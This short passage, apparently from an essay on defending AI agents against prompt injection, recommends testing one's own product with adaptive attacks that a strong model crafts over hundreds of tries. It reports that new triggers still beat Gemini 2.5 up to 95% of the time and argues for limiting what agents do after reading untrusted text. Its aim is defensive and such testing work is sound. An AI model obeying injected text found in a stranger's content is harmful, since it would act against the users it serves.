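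Someone more worried about attacks built for each target would first attack their own product, using the strongest model available, allowing it hundreds of tries, and leaving the product's defences on. They would replay a public collection of attacks much later, because Gemini 2.5 resisted most old triggers while new ones still succeeded up to 95% of the time.

All three developers have reason to limit what an agent can do after it reads a stranger's text, because none of their views implies that a model will resist every attack. They might disagree about how many tasks to give up for this protection. An assistant that only summarises public web pages may need little beyond a well-trained model. Giving up some tasks is easier to justify for an assistant that can send files or move money, and the developer can restore some of them by asking the user to approve each payment to a new account.
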